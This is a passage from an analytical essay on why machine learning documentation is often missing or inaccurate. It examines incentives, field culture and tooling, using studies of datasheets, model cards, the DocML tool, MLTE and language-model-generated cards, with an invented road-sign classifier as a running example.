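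But the employee presumably worked from existing information and ran no new tests. The results by group and condition that a model card should include take far more work if nobody has them yet. Collecting and labelling a few thousand photographs of signs at night would take much longer than 6 hours. So the parts of a card that are quick to write are the ones a safety engineer needs least.

Even gathering existing facts can be slow. A data scientist told Chang and Custis about having to write code to answer each question about a dataset and go through several people to find out one thing about a single feature. Language models can now produce a first draft with little effort, but someone who knows the model being documented still has to check it.

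*SPHERE* (2025) proposes an evaluation card for systems in which people work with AI, but acknowledges that the card could become just another burden on researchers. It cites interviews by Heger and colleagues, in which many practitioners saw documentation as taking time from more important tasks. Some of them would put only the minimum into a datasheet.

### What the author gets back

The writer may save more than the 1 hour in the example. Chang and Custis heard that documentation helps new colleagues learn a project, makes errors easier to trace and stops a company from repeating old mistakes. One engineer said that being able to look back at earlier work saved the team a lot of time.

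These benefits go to the team, though, and they may arrive after the author has left. Chang and Custis's interviewees had major difficulty tracking down people who had changed teams or quit, especially at larger organizations. The benefits also come mostly from good working notes. A colleague tracing an error needs to know which data and settings produced the model, more than which uses the model is unsuitable for. A team could keep excellent notes for itself without producing anything an outsider could use to judge safety.

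An author might also write a card to attract users. Liang and colleagues tested whether this works by writing new cards, averaging just under 600 words, for 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All 42 were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. For comparison, the researchers randomly chose 92 models that met the same conditions and added nothing to them.

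Some models have vastly more downloads than others, so Liang and colleagues divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average. They then compared the three weeks before the new cards went up with the three weeks after. The estimated effect is the change in the models with new cards minus the change in the comparison group, which should remove any rise or fall that affected all models alike. The cards went up in two batches in November 2022:

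| Uploaded in the week of | Models | Change with new cards (95% confidence interval) | Change in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | Not significant |

The larger batch shows no effect, while the smaller one shows a substantial effect with a wide margin of error. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, and downloads in the larger batch's comparison group rose slightly rather than dipping. With only 16 models, a few that happened to become popular that month could have produced much of the 29%. The experiment doesn't establish whether a good card brings in users, and Liang and colleagues call for larger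 randomized studies.

Bigger datasets show that popular models have better documentation, but not which causes which. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) reports this link among the 15,000 most popular models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models and found that cards in the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 in the bottom 80%. The two groups overlap a great deal, and a random model from the top group would have a longer card than a random model from the bottom group only about 65% of the time.

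Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, compared the wording of model cards with a draft documentation standard. In two small samples, they found a weak correlation of about 0.3 between a model's rank by downloads and its card's rank by similarity to the draft. They found no correlation among the most popular models. Even the weak correlation could arise because well-funded teams produce both better models and longer cards, or because success gives a team a reason to improve its card.

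If cards do attract users, this rewards developers for only some of the content. The cards of popular models in Wu and colleagues' data had more code examples and more links to papers and code, and none of the 31 features they measured concerned risks or limitations. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß (2025) examined ten cards along with guidelines and earlier studies, and found that developers emphasize capabilities and reliability while overlooking fairness, explainability and user autonomy. This is roughly what one would expect from people writing for potential users. Pedestrians near a car that uses the sign classifier are not potential users, and a frank account of the classifier's errors at night might put customers off.

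### Whether anyone asks for the document

Hugging Face doesn't require a model card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that 753,881 of its 2.3 million models had no README in December 2025.

Business customers seem to be more demanding. In their 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest and took the top three places. A business that builds a product on someone else's model has good reason to ask what went into that model. The comparison included only four such companies, however, and not all customers want documentation. Consultants told Chang and Custis that some clients requested thorough documentation while others explicitly told them not to prioritize it. One interviewee thought most people would call technical support before reading any documentation.

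Complying with an outside demand can also reveal a benefit that a company had missed. One well-funded company in Hopkins and Booth's sample spent over six months of engineering time changing how it handled data to comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The interviewee complained about processing deletion requests but thought the work had been immensely beneficial, because the company now understood its own data better. If so, the company had been neglecting something in its own interest, and a mismatch between who does the work and who benefits can't be the whole explanation. Most of the other interviewees said the law had made no substantial difference to their work.

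### Trade secrets and legal risk

A company may have reasons to withhold a document even if it took no effort to write, such as protecting trade secrets. Chang and Custis found that organizations were generally hesitant to disclose how their models worked. Wan and colleagues found that the largest developers disclose especially little about training data and computing power, which would presumably interest competitors.

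Secrecy can explain why a company doesn't publish a document, but not why it doesn't write one, since it could keep the document for its own staff or show it to a regulator in confidence. Secrecy is also a poor explanation for the gaps in documentation on Hugging Face, where many developers have already given away the model itself. They describe training far more often than limitations, even though describing limitations would reveal much less to a competitor.

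Fear of legal liability could discourage people from writing things down even in private. If the sign classifier misread a speed limit and this led to a crash, an internal list of likely misreadings might help show in court that the manufacturer had known about the danger. The evidence that this fear keeps practitioners from writing is indirect. The explanation seems most plausible for training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, and a published list of sources could make the next such case easier to bring.

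Liability can also be a reason to write, because a developer who has issued a warning can later point to it. Liang and colleagues found disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 11.6% of all limitations sections, but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. The developers with the most users presumably have the most to lose. A disclaimer takes a minute to write and may protect its author, but a safety engineer can't learn from it which signs the model misreads or how often.

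## The culture explanation: what the field regards as good work

Some practitioners might not write a useful datasheet even if their employer paid them well for it. Culture here means the shared vocabulary, expected skills, and standards for good work that people in a field learn from their training and colleagues. It overlaps with incentives, because employers tend to reward what a field admires.

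We can separate the incentive explanation from the culture explanation by imagining that the company that makes the sign classifier suddenly bases promotions on documentation and gives everyone time to write it. If incentives were the only obstacle, good documents should soon follow. If culture were also an obstacle, the company would get plenty of documents, but many would lack what a safety engineer needs, because the staff wouldn't know what to write or see why anyone wanted it.

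### Fourteen practitioners fill in a datasheet

Heger and colleagues ran an exercise in the summer of 2020 that comes fairly close to this test. They recruited 14 practitioners from four teams at one large technology company, mostly data scientists, machine learning scientists and software engineers. After a first interview, each participant received an example of a well-made datasheet and a form with 51 datasheet questions to answer about a dataset they had recently worked with. A second interview followed about two weeks later. The answers did not affect anyone's promotion, but the participants had agreed to spend the time, which removed part of the incentive problem.

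Participants mostly wanted to know whether the company's privacy policies allowed them to use a dataset. They gave much less thought to whether anyone should use it, or what might go wrong. They generally didn't connect the datasheet's questions with possible harms until the interviewers prompted them, in some cases more than once. Even a participant who had trained to be a team's contact person for responsible AI listed other benefits of the datasheet first and needed a prompt to make the connection.

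The responses to three of the questions show the problem. The last column has invented answers for the sign photographs, of the kind a safety engineer could use:

| Datasheet question | Participants' responses | Sign photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Why did someone create the dataset? | One wrote only that it was for training a named model | To add German signs at dusk, which the older photographs lacked |
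| Are there tasks it should not be used for? | Five said no in some form; others listed only policy restrictions | Reading signs in snow, because no photograph contains any |
| Could anything about the data lead to harm in later uses? | "Too broad"; hard to think of future uses; "cannot predict the future" | Nine in ten photographs are from daytime, so a model may misread limits at night |

One participant objected to speculating about how the data might affect people. This person argued that anyone could abuse any data, so the document should list the approved uses. The objection was about what belongs in a good document, not the time needed to write one, and Gebru and colleagues, who wrote the questions, had a different view. Another participant worried that a list of previous uses would make people less creative about new ones.

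Participants also wrote largely for themselves. Many didn't explain terms that an outsider wouldn't know. When they couldn't answer a question, they often left it blank, and only one asked a colleague to confirm an answer. One participant said their team had never thought of documenting its data so that outsiders could understand it without asking. The habit seems to be common. Heger and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of data scientists expected others to reuse their datasets, but between a quarter and a third didn't label the columns.

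Incentives could account for some of this. Only one of the 11 datasheets that the researchers analysed had consistently detailed answers, and people who volunteer for a research exercise may reasonably do the minimum. The interest in approval also has an incentive behind it, since one participant described engineers' fear of facing a disciplinary committee over a single mistake with data. Staff who can get into trouble for unapproved use will care about approval, and after some years they may come to see it as a document's main purpose.

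But lack of reward is a poor explanation for why participants, once prompted, could often see how the questions related to harm, since their rewards hadn't changed. They had been missing an idea, apparently one that an interviewer could supply in a few minutes, though seeing the connection in an interview is easier than writing a useful answer about it. Heger and colleagues also point to an experiment by Karen Boyd, published in 2021, in which practitioners who received a datasheet along with a dataset raised ethical problems earlier and more often than those who didn't. So practitioners can reason about harm when someone else has set out the facts.

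Practitioners can also learn the value of documentation from experience. One of the four teams began keeping its own records of where data came from after somebody built a model on a dataset that had no such record. A team member called that data very useful, but useless without documentation. The team had learned to care about origin and permission, but one of its engineers still found many of the other documentation questions irrelevant.

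The exercise has several weaknesses as a test of culture. All 14 participants worked at one company. Heger and colleagues gave them every question, in a Word document, although Gebru and colleagues had advised adapting the list. Ten participants chose data that arrives continuously, which the datasheet fit poorly. And 12 were describing data that would not leave the company, so they may have thought it unlikely that a reader would know nothing about it.

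### What earns respect

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) traces the underlying problem to status. The study interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, whose models were meant for purposes such as detecting cancer or landslides. Building new models earned admiration, while data work was seen as a routine chore.

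Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced a data cascade, the study's term for a problem with the data that causes further problems, which come to light much later. Some teams, for example, had trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use because of small specks of dust. A team that trained the sign classifier only on photographs from a spotless camera could make the same mistake. Someone who had to record the conditions in which the photographs were taken might notice it in time.

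The practitioners in these interviews knew that data quality mattered, and Sambasivan and colleagues describe them as deeply committed to the vulnerable people their systems were for. They typically had a degree in an AI-related subject and more than four years of experience, but they lacked training in working with experts from other fields and in understanding how a model affects people. With better rewards, they would presumably have wanted to write good documents but struggled with parts of them. However, the 92% figure covers everyone who had trouble with data, whether or not they had documented it. Status is also hard to separate from incentives, since admired work tends to lead to better jobs.

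Other fields have different ideas of good data work. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral et al., 2024) compares machine learning with data curation, in which archivists and other specialists maintain data for future use. Curators follow a written policy on what to keep and what to discard, and they weigh the benefits and risks of keeping it, so they might well turn down another million sign photographs of unknown origin. In much of machine learning, the aim is to collect as much data as possible, and papers present the size of a new dataset as an achievement.

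Bhardwaj and colleagues turned the curators' standards into a scoring guide with 19 criteria and applied it to 25 datasets from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Six of the datasets had no datasheet or similar document. The other 19 had documentation with gaps or unclear passages, sometimes because the creators had altered a standard form and lost important details. The datasets came from the conference's track for datasets and benchmarks, so their creators probably cared more about data than most practitioners do.

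The scoring also showed that people can use the same word, "reliable," to mean different things. Curators call a dataset reliable if it truthfully represents the facts it is about, whereas in computing the word usually means consistent performance. By the computing standard, a collection of sign photographs could be reliable even if hundreds of its labels were wrong. One rater gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a maintenance plan and a permanent identifier, while another gave it none because the documentation did not cover reliability when people reused the data.

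The raters were the researchers themselves, with varying knowledge of the two fields, so this is only indirect evidence about practitioners. Their disagreements fell from 32% in the training round to 7% in the last one, as they revised the guide and gained practice. Bhardwaj and colleagues can't say which helped more, but a few people mostly overcame the difference in vocabulary within 25 datasets, so it doesn't look like a permanent barrier.

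Documentation for popular datasets has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined it for 100 datasets on Hugging Face and three other sites. Information on how to use the dataset was the most common, while information on how the data came about and who would maintain it was very scarce.

### Engineers as their colleagues describe them

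The best-known remark about culture comes from Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Between June and August 2022, they interviewed 30 people who worked at six companies on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Each interview first covered how the person assessed such risks and what got in the way. The interviewer then introduced FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and asked for first impressions.

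A product manager said that the two methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". This seems like a clear statement of the culture explanation, though the manager also said that engineering teams would do such work themselves only if the company dramatically changed its incentives. Many of the others also expected industry culture and a lack of expertise to get in the way, although they thought the methods would bring useful structure.

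Rismani and colleagues found no agreed definition of social and ethical risk. Another product manager said that sociologists started from harm, whereas engineers often thought in terms of failure. The difference would matter for the sign classifier, because a model that reaches its accuracy target hasn't failed in the engineer's sense, even if most of its remaining errors are misread speed limits.

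Engineers tended to prefer technical remedies, such as retraining a model or filtering its output, while ethicists and designers were more likely to suggest a new policy or a change to the product. A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is an early step in STPA. Some participants in engineering roles saw the point of defining risks but felt poorly equipped to do it and wanted formal guidelines.

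Only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, and eight were managers. Much of the evidence about engineering culture therefore comes from people who regularly ask engineers to change things, as did some of Chang and Custis's evidence. An ethics adviser whose request isn't acted on can't easily tell whether the engineer didn't understand it, disagreed with it or had no time. The advisers may be right about the culture, but the engineers might have described the same meetings quite differently.

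For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four in industry, three consultants and an instructor. They suspected that many did not take part because admitting knowledge of a risk can create legal liability. Two of those who agreed asked to see the questions first.

One systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from the safety team because they did not consider the team "technical enough". Another team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Higher pay wouldn't obviously fix either problem, since both concern whose knowledge is valued. Without the designer, the hazard analysis might miss how drivers react when the sign display is wrong.

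Martelaro and colleagues use the word "culture" loosely. Their examples of good culture include a company that paid a bonus to employees whose reported hazards later occurred, which is plainly an incentive. One consultant complained that some organizations did hazard analysis mainly to placate newer recruits. That is a bad reason to do it, but it would mean that newer staff had started to expect the analysis.

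The instructor taught fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and saw no sign that students used it in their later work. This is weak evidence, because teachers see little of what their former students do, but it suggests that a course may not be enough. A graduate who joins a team where nobody uses the method has little chance to practise it. All eight interviewees thought it important to consider hazards, and Martelaro and colleagues mainly blamed methods that didn't meet practitioners' needs.

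### Whether culture is just a name for what is left over

Culture explains little if it is only a name for whatever remains after researchers account for money, time and tools, because no evidence could count against it. Saying only that a company has the wrong culture has this problem. The overnight test gives the explanation some testable content, because it implies that people who have a good reason to document their data will still leave out what their field doesn't regard as part of the job. This turned out to be largely false for one group of researchers.

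*On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared papers from scientific data journals with 232 papers from the NeurIPS datasets track, which began in 2021. The track encourages authors to attach documentation of the dataset. Here is how often the papers covered three topics:

| Topic | NeurIPS track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalizes | 65.1% | 8.1% |
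| Social concerns | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| Context of the speech (language datasets only) | 72.2% | 17.2% |

Machine learning researchers thus mentioned the limits of their data far more often than scientists in other fields. Subject matter could explain the difference in social concerns, because measurements of river temperature, for example, raise few of them. It explains the difference in mentions of limits less convincingly, because river measurements have limits too.

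This is probably the closest real version of the overnight test. A respected conference offered publication for good datasets and encouraged documentation, and most authors knew to discuss limitations. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found any content on such matters in only 9% of the Hugging Face dataset cards they sampled. A field-wide lack of understanding can't explain such a large gap between two places where people publish machine learning data. The NeurIPS authors are a select group, though, and a paper could count as covering limitations without covering them well. The 25 datasets that Bhardwaj and colleagues found lacking came from the same track.

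Practitioners in safety-critical industries also seem to have different standards from those in Heger's exercise. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people at nine organizations, held between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical AI. It concludes that these practitioners judged data by whether it could support a specific claim about a system, which is close to how a safety engineer judges evidence in an assurance case.

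One product owner gave an example from crash data. The most severe crashes destroy the car's recording hardware, so they never enter the dataset. A team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood them, yet be missing the tenth of crashes that accounts for 95% of fatal accidents. This gap would be an excellent answer to the datasheet question about which tasks the data shouldn't be used for.

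A participant who worked on large language models said that data had to pass every legal check before it could be used for training, and that the difficulty of knowing what was legal was a serious obstacle. The car specialists cared more about whether the data covered the situations in which the car must behave safely.

This is weak evidence of progress since 2020, because the two groups differ in too many ways. Gopinath and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks, asked different questions and included people such as a quality lead whose job is to think about these problems. Practitioners at car makers could also have learned what to look for from their companies' safety engineers and safety standards. If so, the relevant culture belongs to the workplace or the industry more than to machine learning as a whole.

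People who knew what mattered did not necessarily record it from end to end. Teams could explain their own data source, model or check, but often nobody was responsible for the links between them, and a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. A practitioner who understood the problem with the crash data might still have no document to record it in and no colleague whose job was to read it.

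### What ordinary software developers neglect too

People have long complained about poor documentation in all kinds of software. Uddin and Robillard's *How API Documentation Fails* (2015), a survey of software professionals, lists incomplete, ambiguous and outdated content among the common faults. Aghajani and colleagues found similar faults when they sorted developers' complaints for *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled* (2019). A machine learning team's outdated wiki therefore needs no explanation specific to machine learning.

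That documentation helps programmers use a piece of software, though, and few people would try to judge from it whether a system is safe. The use of hazard analysis depends on whether an industry is regulated. Interviewees told Martelaro and colleagues that formal methods were mainly found in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. A developer of an ordinary web shop is unlikely to have written an FMEA worksheet either.

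The low status of data work may be more distinctive of machine learning, but only by degree. Sambasivan and colleagues note that people in many other fields also undervalue data work. They criticise machine learning practitioners for doing so even though the behaviour of their products depends on data.

The habit of treating code as documentation is a better candidate for something peculiar to machine learning. Other programmers share the habit, but it serves machine learning practitioners less well. Several participants in Heger's exercise thought that scripts were the best documentation of a dataset, and one called the code "the source of truth". This attitude is reasonable for a conventional program, because the code determines what the program does and a patient reader can work out the rules from it, even if the reasons for them are lost.

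The training script for the sign classifier contains no such rules. It records how someone processed the photographs and trained the model, but not which signs the model misreads at night, who labelled the photographs, or which pictures were thrown away before the script first ran. A developer can at least read an undocumented program, but a practitioner who inherits undocumented photographs may be unable to recover what their collectors knew.

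## The tooling explanation: documents kept apart from the work

According to the tooling explanation, documentation is missing, thin or out of date mainly because it is kept apart from the work. Even a practitioner who has time to write a model card and knows what belongs in it might produce a bad one. The work takes place in a notebook, while the card is a separate file that people tend to write just before release, when they have forgotten the reasons for many of their choices. After release, the code and data keep changing, but the card is not updated.

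The tooling explanation overlaps with the incentive explanation, because better tools make documents easier to write. But it also implies that practitioners are willing to write documents and only lack good tools. If so, a good tool should lead to good documents even if employers don't change what they reward.

### How retraining makes a card false

Suppose the team behind the sign classifier adds 6,000 photographs taken at dusk to its 40,000 training photographs and retrains the model. The result reads signs better at night but slightly worse by day, and it goes into the car as version 4. The training script replaces the model file but doesn't touch the model card, which now compares with the truth like this (the figures are invented):

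| The card, written for version 3 | The truth about version 4 | What an update would take |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | Version 4 | A script that copies the version number |
| 40,000 training photographs, nine in ten by day | 46,000, fewer than eight in ten by day | A script that counts the photographs |
| 99% correct by day, 91% at night | 98% by day, 94% at night | Running the tests again |
| No snow in the test photographs | Still true, but the model now also misreads signs against a low sun | Somebody who looks at the new mistakes |

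In daylight, the model now misreads twice as many signs as a reader would expect from the card. The card looks as complete as before, so a safety engineer has no particular reason to doubt it.

Toma and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The Whisper paper describes sound split into 80 frequency channels, but the configuration file of the third large version specifies 128. The paper and configuration file for the language model BLOOM give vocabulary sizes that differ by 200. A model with the wrong number in its configuration file would normally fail to run, so somebody would fix it, but a wrong number in a paper or model card doesn't break anything.

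### DocML: a model card inside the notebook

Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML to bring the card and the work together. It is an extension for JupyterLab, a widely used program for editing notebooks, and it works like this:

1. A panel beside the notebook lists the sections of a model card, so that headings such as "Ethical Considerations" stay in view while the practitioner works.
2. When the practitioner points at a heading, a short description of the section appears. Links lead to good examples from published cards.
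3. Clicking "edit" creates a text cell in the notebook itself. The panel assembles the card from these cells, so there is only one copy of the text to maintain.
4. DocML sorts the notebook's code into stages, such as data cleaning and model training, by recognising commands from common programming libraries. The practitioner can correct the sorting. A navigation bar then leads from a section of the card to the code it describes.
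5. When the practitioner exports the finished card, DocML points out any sections that are still empty.

The links in step 4 are based on a practice in safety-critical software, where regulators often require developers to show which code belongs to which document. If somebody changes the training code, DocML doesn't update the card's training section, but the links make the two easier to compare. The check in step 5 only looks for empty sections, so it would accept a useless sentence.

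Bhat and colleagues tested DocML on 16 people who had experience with notebooks and had shared at least one model. They randomly assigned eight to work with DocML and eight without it. Each participant received an unfinished notebook and a poor model card, and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. The first was to choose between two models in the notebook and complete the documentation. The second was to build a new model from the same dataset and update the card.

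The researchers had planted three errors in the card. Its descriptions of the software library, the training settings and one feature of the data didn't match the notebook. They didn't tell the participants about the errors, but encouraged them to make the card more accurate.

| Outcome | With DocML | Without DocML |
|---|---|---|
| People who added something about ethics | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| People who kept the card and the notebook's own text consistent in the first task | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
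| Planted errors corrected | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The second row is the best evidence for the tooling explanation. People without DocML had two sets of text to maintain, and most of them corrected the card but not the notebook. This problem largely disappeared for people with DocML, who had only one copy to maintain.

The third row fits the explanation poorly, because a link from card to code should help people find errors such as an outdated training setting. Seven of the eight DocML users navigated with the links, while people without them scrolled through the notebook looking for the right code. But finding the code faster didn't lead the DocML users to correct more errors. They may have spent the time they saved reading the descriptions of unfamiliar sections.

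One DocML user described the sensitive data in the model and how its use might affect two groups of people, and two others noted that the model used race and ethnicity. This is more about ethics than most published cards contain, but the numbers are small. If three of the 16 participants would have written about ethics in either group, a random split would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. That person corrected two of the planted errors, so the seven who had the tool throughout corrected only 7 of 21.

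It is also unclear which part of DocML made the difference. Its users saw the heading "Ethical Considerations", whereas the others had a card with only a few sections and had to remember the rest. A plain list of headings might have worked just as well, and three people in the group without DocML said afterwards that they would have liked a template. Hugging Face already offers a template, but most users leave much of it empty.

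An hour-long lab study can't show whether a model card stays accurate over a year of retraining. It also isn't a good test of reminders, because every participant had just been told about model cards. Bhat and colleagues would have preferred to watch developers use DocML in their normal work over a long period, but thought this infeasible because so few people wrote model cards.

### Specifications and descriptions that a program can read

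Another way to keep a document accurate is to have a program produce it from test results. In *MLTEing Models*, Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, mostly at the US Army's AI Integration Center and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a framework for this called MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt"). They argued that popular programs for logging experiments record results but not what they mean for the whole system, and that model cards don't set out the requirements a model has to meet.

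MLTE starts with people. The model's developers and their customer agree on goals for accuracy, and the developers test and revise the model until it seems ready. The developers then meet the people responsible for the whole system and agree on a specification, which is a list of properties the model must have. For the sign classifier, one property might be that it reads signs reliably at night. The rest happens in code:

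- A measurement produces a result, such as the share of night photographs that the model reads correctly.
- A validator compares the result with an acceptable value, for example at least 95%.
- A report combines the specification with the outcomes.

Version 4, at 94%, would fail because it doesn't meet the report's threshold, which somebody outside the model team has agreed to. Rerunning the code after each retraining would also keep the report up to date. Such a report is close to a small assurance case, and pyAC, a tool for writing assurance cases in Python, takes the same approach.

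MLTE's weak point is its reliance on the meeting to produce these requirements, since the library can't supply any that people miss. If nobody thinks of low sun, for example, a model that fails in it will still pass. The model teams that Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed seldom received such requirements. Practitioners had not yet evaluated MLTE when Maffey and colleagues published their proposal in 2023.

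For datasets, the closest equivalent is a description with fixed fields that a program can read. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a format for machine learning datasets, and *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) adds a vocabulary for the subjects that datasheets cover. Search engines already use simpler descriptions to index datasets.

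If the sign photographs had such a description, a car maker's software could reject any version that left the field for who labelled them blank. The software couldn't check whether the answer was true, or whether it was more useful than the placeholders that Erfan and colleagues found on Hugging Face. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets were not meant to replace formats for classifying datasets or systems for tracking their versions, so Croissant and datasheets can be used together.

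### Cards written by language models

The most direct way to remove the work of writing is to have a language model do it. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) describes an early test in which language models used research papers to answer 20 general questions about machine learning models. They performed poorly, often repeating memorised answers that weren't in the papers and naming datasets that don't exist. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) describes a system that used GPT-3.5 and retrieved relevant passages before writing. Its cards scored higher than human-written ones for completeness, objectivity and clarity.

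Toma and colleagues' 2026 system, MCGenie, gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, the files that accompany a machine learning model and any research paper about it. Gemini must fill in a standard template, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the files contain no answer. Before testing MCGenie on 48 models, the researchers removed the existing model cards.

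A jury of language models compared each section of the cards with the source files and found no errors in 54% of the cards. One of the two main jurors was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had written the cards, so this figure may be too high. On the other hand, the researchers didn't confirm by hand that every error the jury reported was real. In about 60% of the reported errors, the card contradicted the source it cited, for example about the size of a dataset. About 23% were guesses that no source supported, such as a claim about a model's language abilities based only on its name. The rest involved sources that contradicted each other or that the jury couldn't find.

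MCGenie's empty sections are more informative than its errors. Twenty-six of the models had a research paper. Toma and colleagues generated those cards again without the paper, leaving mostly code and configuration files, and counted how often MCGenie found nothing to write:

| Section | Empty without the paper |
|---|---|
| Model type | 0 of 26 |
| Preparation of training data | 4 of 26 |
| Ethical considerations | 18 of 26 |
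| Uses out of scope | 19 of 26 |
| Recommendations | 20 of 26 |
| Reasons for choosing the training data | 26 of 26 |

Code shows what a team did, but rarely why they did it or what their model is unsuitable for. If the practitioner never wrote those things down, the language model can only leave a gap or invent something.

Language models invent content most often in the sections where it does the most harm. In a separate test, Toma and colleagues asked a model only to move the text of existing cards into standard sections without adding anything, but it added or distorted content in about a tenth of the sections. This happened most often in the sections on intended users and on ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of 48 cards. In ten cards the model pasted the template's own instructions into the ethics section, and in the card for a DeepSeek chatbot it added broad statements about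 safety practices that weren't in the original. Toma and colleagues regard such additions as vague and easy to correct. That may be true for the developer, but a safety engineer who sees only the finished card can't tell an invented safety practice from a real one.

*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deliberately fills the gaps. When a model's paper and web page contain nothing about a subject, the system consults the cards of similar models. It never copies facts specific to one model, such as its developer's name, but it may infer intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations. This seems risky for safety documentation. Two sign classifiers with the same design can have quite different weaknesses if only one team photographed signs in snow, and a borrowed limitation gives the impression that somebody tested for it.

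The same work casts some doubt on language models as judges. Two models gave the system's dataset cards the highest marks on all five measures, but two groups of students who scored a sample both ranked cards completed by trained annotators first on all five.

A larger test also found some subjects harder to document than others. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write cards for 2,541 models and datasets from the research papers alone. The best model omitted 21% of the fields that were filled in the reference model cards. On average, the ten filled more than 70% of the fields on plainly stated matters, such as a model's design, but fewer than half of those on ethics and maintenance. The reference cards were also produced largely by language models, so they are an imperfect standard.

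These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably misread fewer files. A language model that can run programs could also measure how the sign classifier performs at night, which MCGenie didn't attempt. But it couldn't measure who labelled the photographs, why the team threw some of them away, or which cars the team had in mind. Somebody has to provide that information, preferably while they still remember it.

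### Whether anyone should automate the writing

Gebru and colleagues keep datasheets manual because answering the questions makes people reflect, and that reason also applies to the parts a machine could do well. If the sign team has to state which conditions the dataset will cover before it collects any photographs, somebody may notice that there are no plans for snow and arrange a trip to the Alps. A card generated a year later can accurately record that the photographs contain no snow, but the model will already be finished.

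*Data Cards* (2022), which proposes another form of dataset documentation, offers some support. The questions that people found easiest to answer were relatively little use. The hardest asked for the reasoning behind human decisions, which people had to put into words for the first time. These were difficult to automate, but they helped the dataset's creators and users assess risks and plan what to do about them, and sometimes see how to build a better dataset.

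The case for generating cards automatically is that developers would often write none otherwise, and a form that nobody fills in can't prompt reflection. Zhang and colleagues argue in *MetaGAI* that cards are especially likely to be missing among small developers who share their models online and have no staff for documentation.

Writing by hand doesn't guarantee reflection either. The practitioners in Heger and colleagues' exercise wrote by hand, but mostly thought about harm only when an interviewer prompted them. A language model could provide similar prompts, such as a question about why the sign team has no photographs of snow, rather than write a sentence about the gap for the team.

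The two sides disagree less about the routine parts of a card, such as the version number or the count of photographs. Hardly anyone gains insight from filling these in, so a script might as well do it. Bhat and colleagues divided the work in roughly this way, letting DocML sort the code automatically but leaving all the text to the practitioner, because generated text introduces errors and biases. Zhang and colleagues would have a language model draft the whole card for a person to check. A checker who knows the model being documented can catch a false statement fairly easily, but is less likely to notice that a hazard is missing. The tests of generated cards scored only the text, so they don't show whether developers think less about their models when they start from a draft.

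### Free tools and what followed

If a lack of tools were the main obstacle, free tools should have made a visible difference. Google released one, the Model Card Toolkit, in 2020. Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* acknowledged that writing a model card took substantial time and effort. According to TensorFlow's *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency* (2020), the toolkit provided a standard set of fields, code to turn them into a readable card, and a component that filled in some fields automatically.

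Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub for code that used the toolkit and found one repository with a valid model card. Another 23 repositories had cards that their authors had written without it. The search covered only public code, so it missed any use inside companies. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded 1,182 downloads in a month around mid-2024 and 76 repositories that listed the toolkit as a requirement. But some of the 76 were copies of Google's own research code, and downloading the toolkit doesn't mean that someone used it to make a model card.

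Google eventually handed the toolkit over to volunteers, as the developer codesue announced in *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*. According to Ecosyste.ms, its code was last updated in July 2023, and the repository has been closed to changes since 27 September 2024.

A shortage of tools can't be the whole explanation when practitioners leave so many of them unused. This toolkit may have been the wrong tool. Its automatic component worked only for teams that already kept their records in a particular Google format, and everyone else had to enter the information themselves, in code. Bhat and colleagues suspect that it failed because it reported statistics well but helped little with intentions, concerns and ethics. But Liang and colleagues list other tools that practitioners could have used, including a Hugging Face web page for writing cards from scratch and an automatic generator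 for conversational AI.

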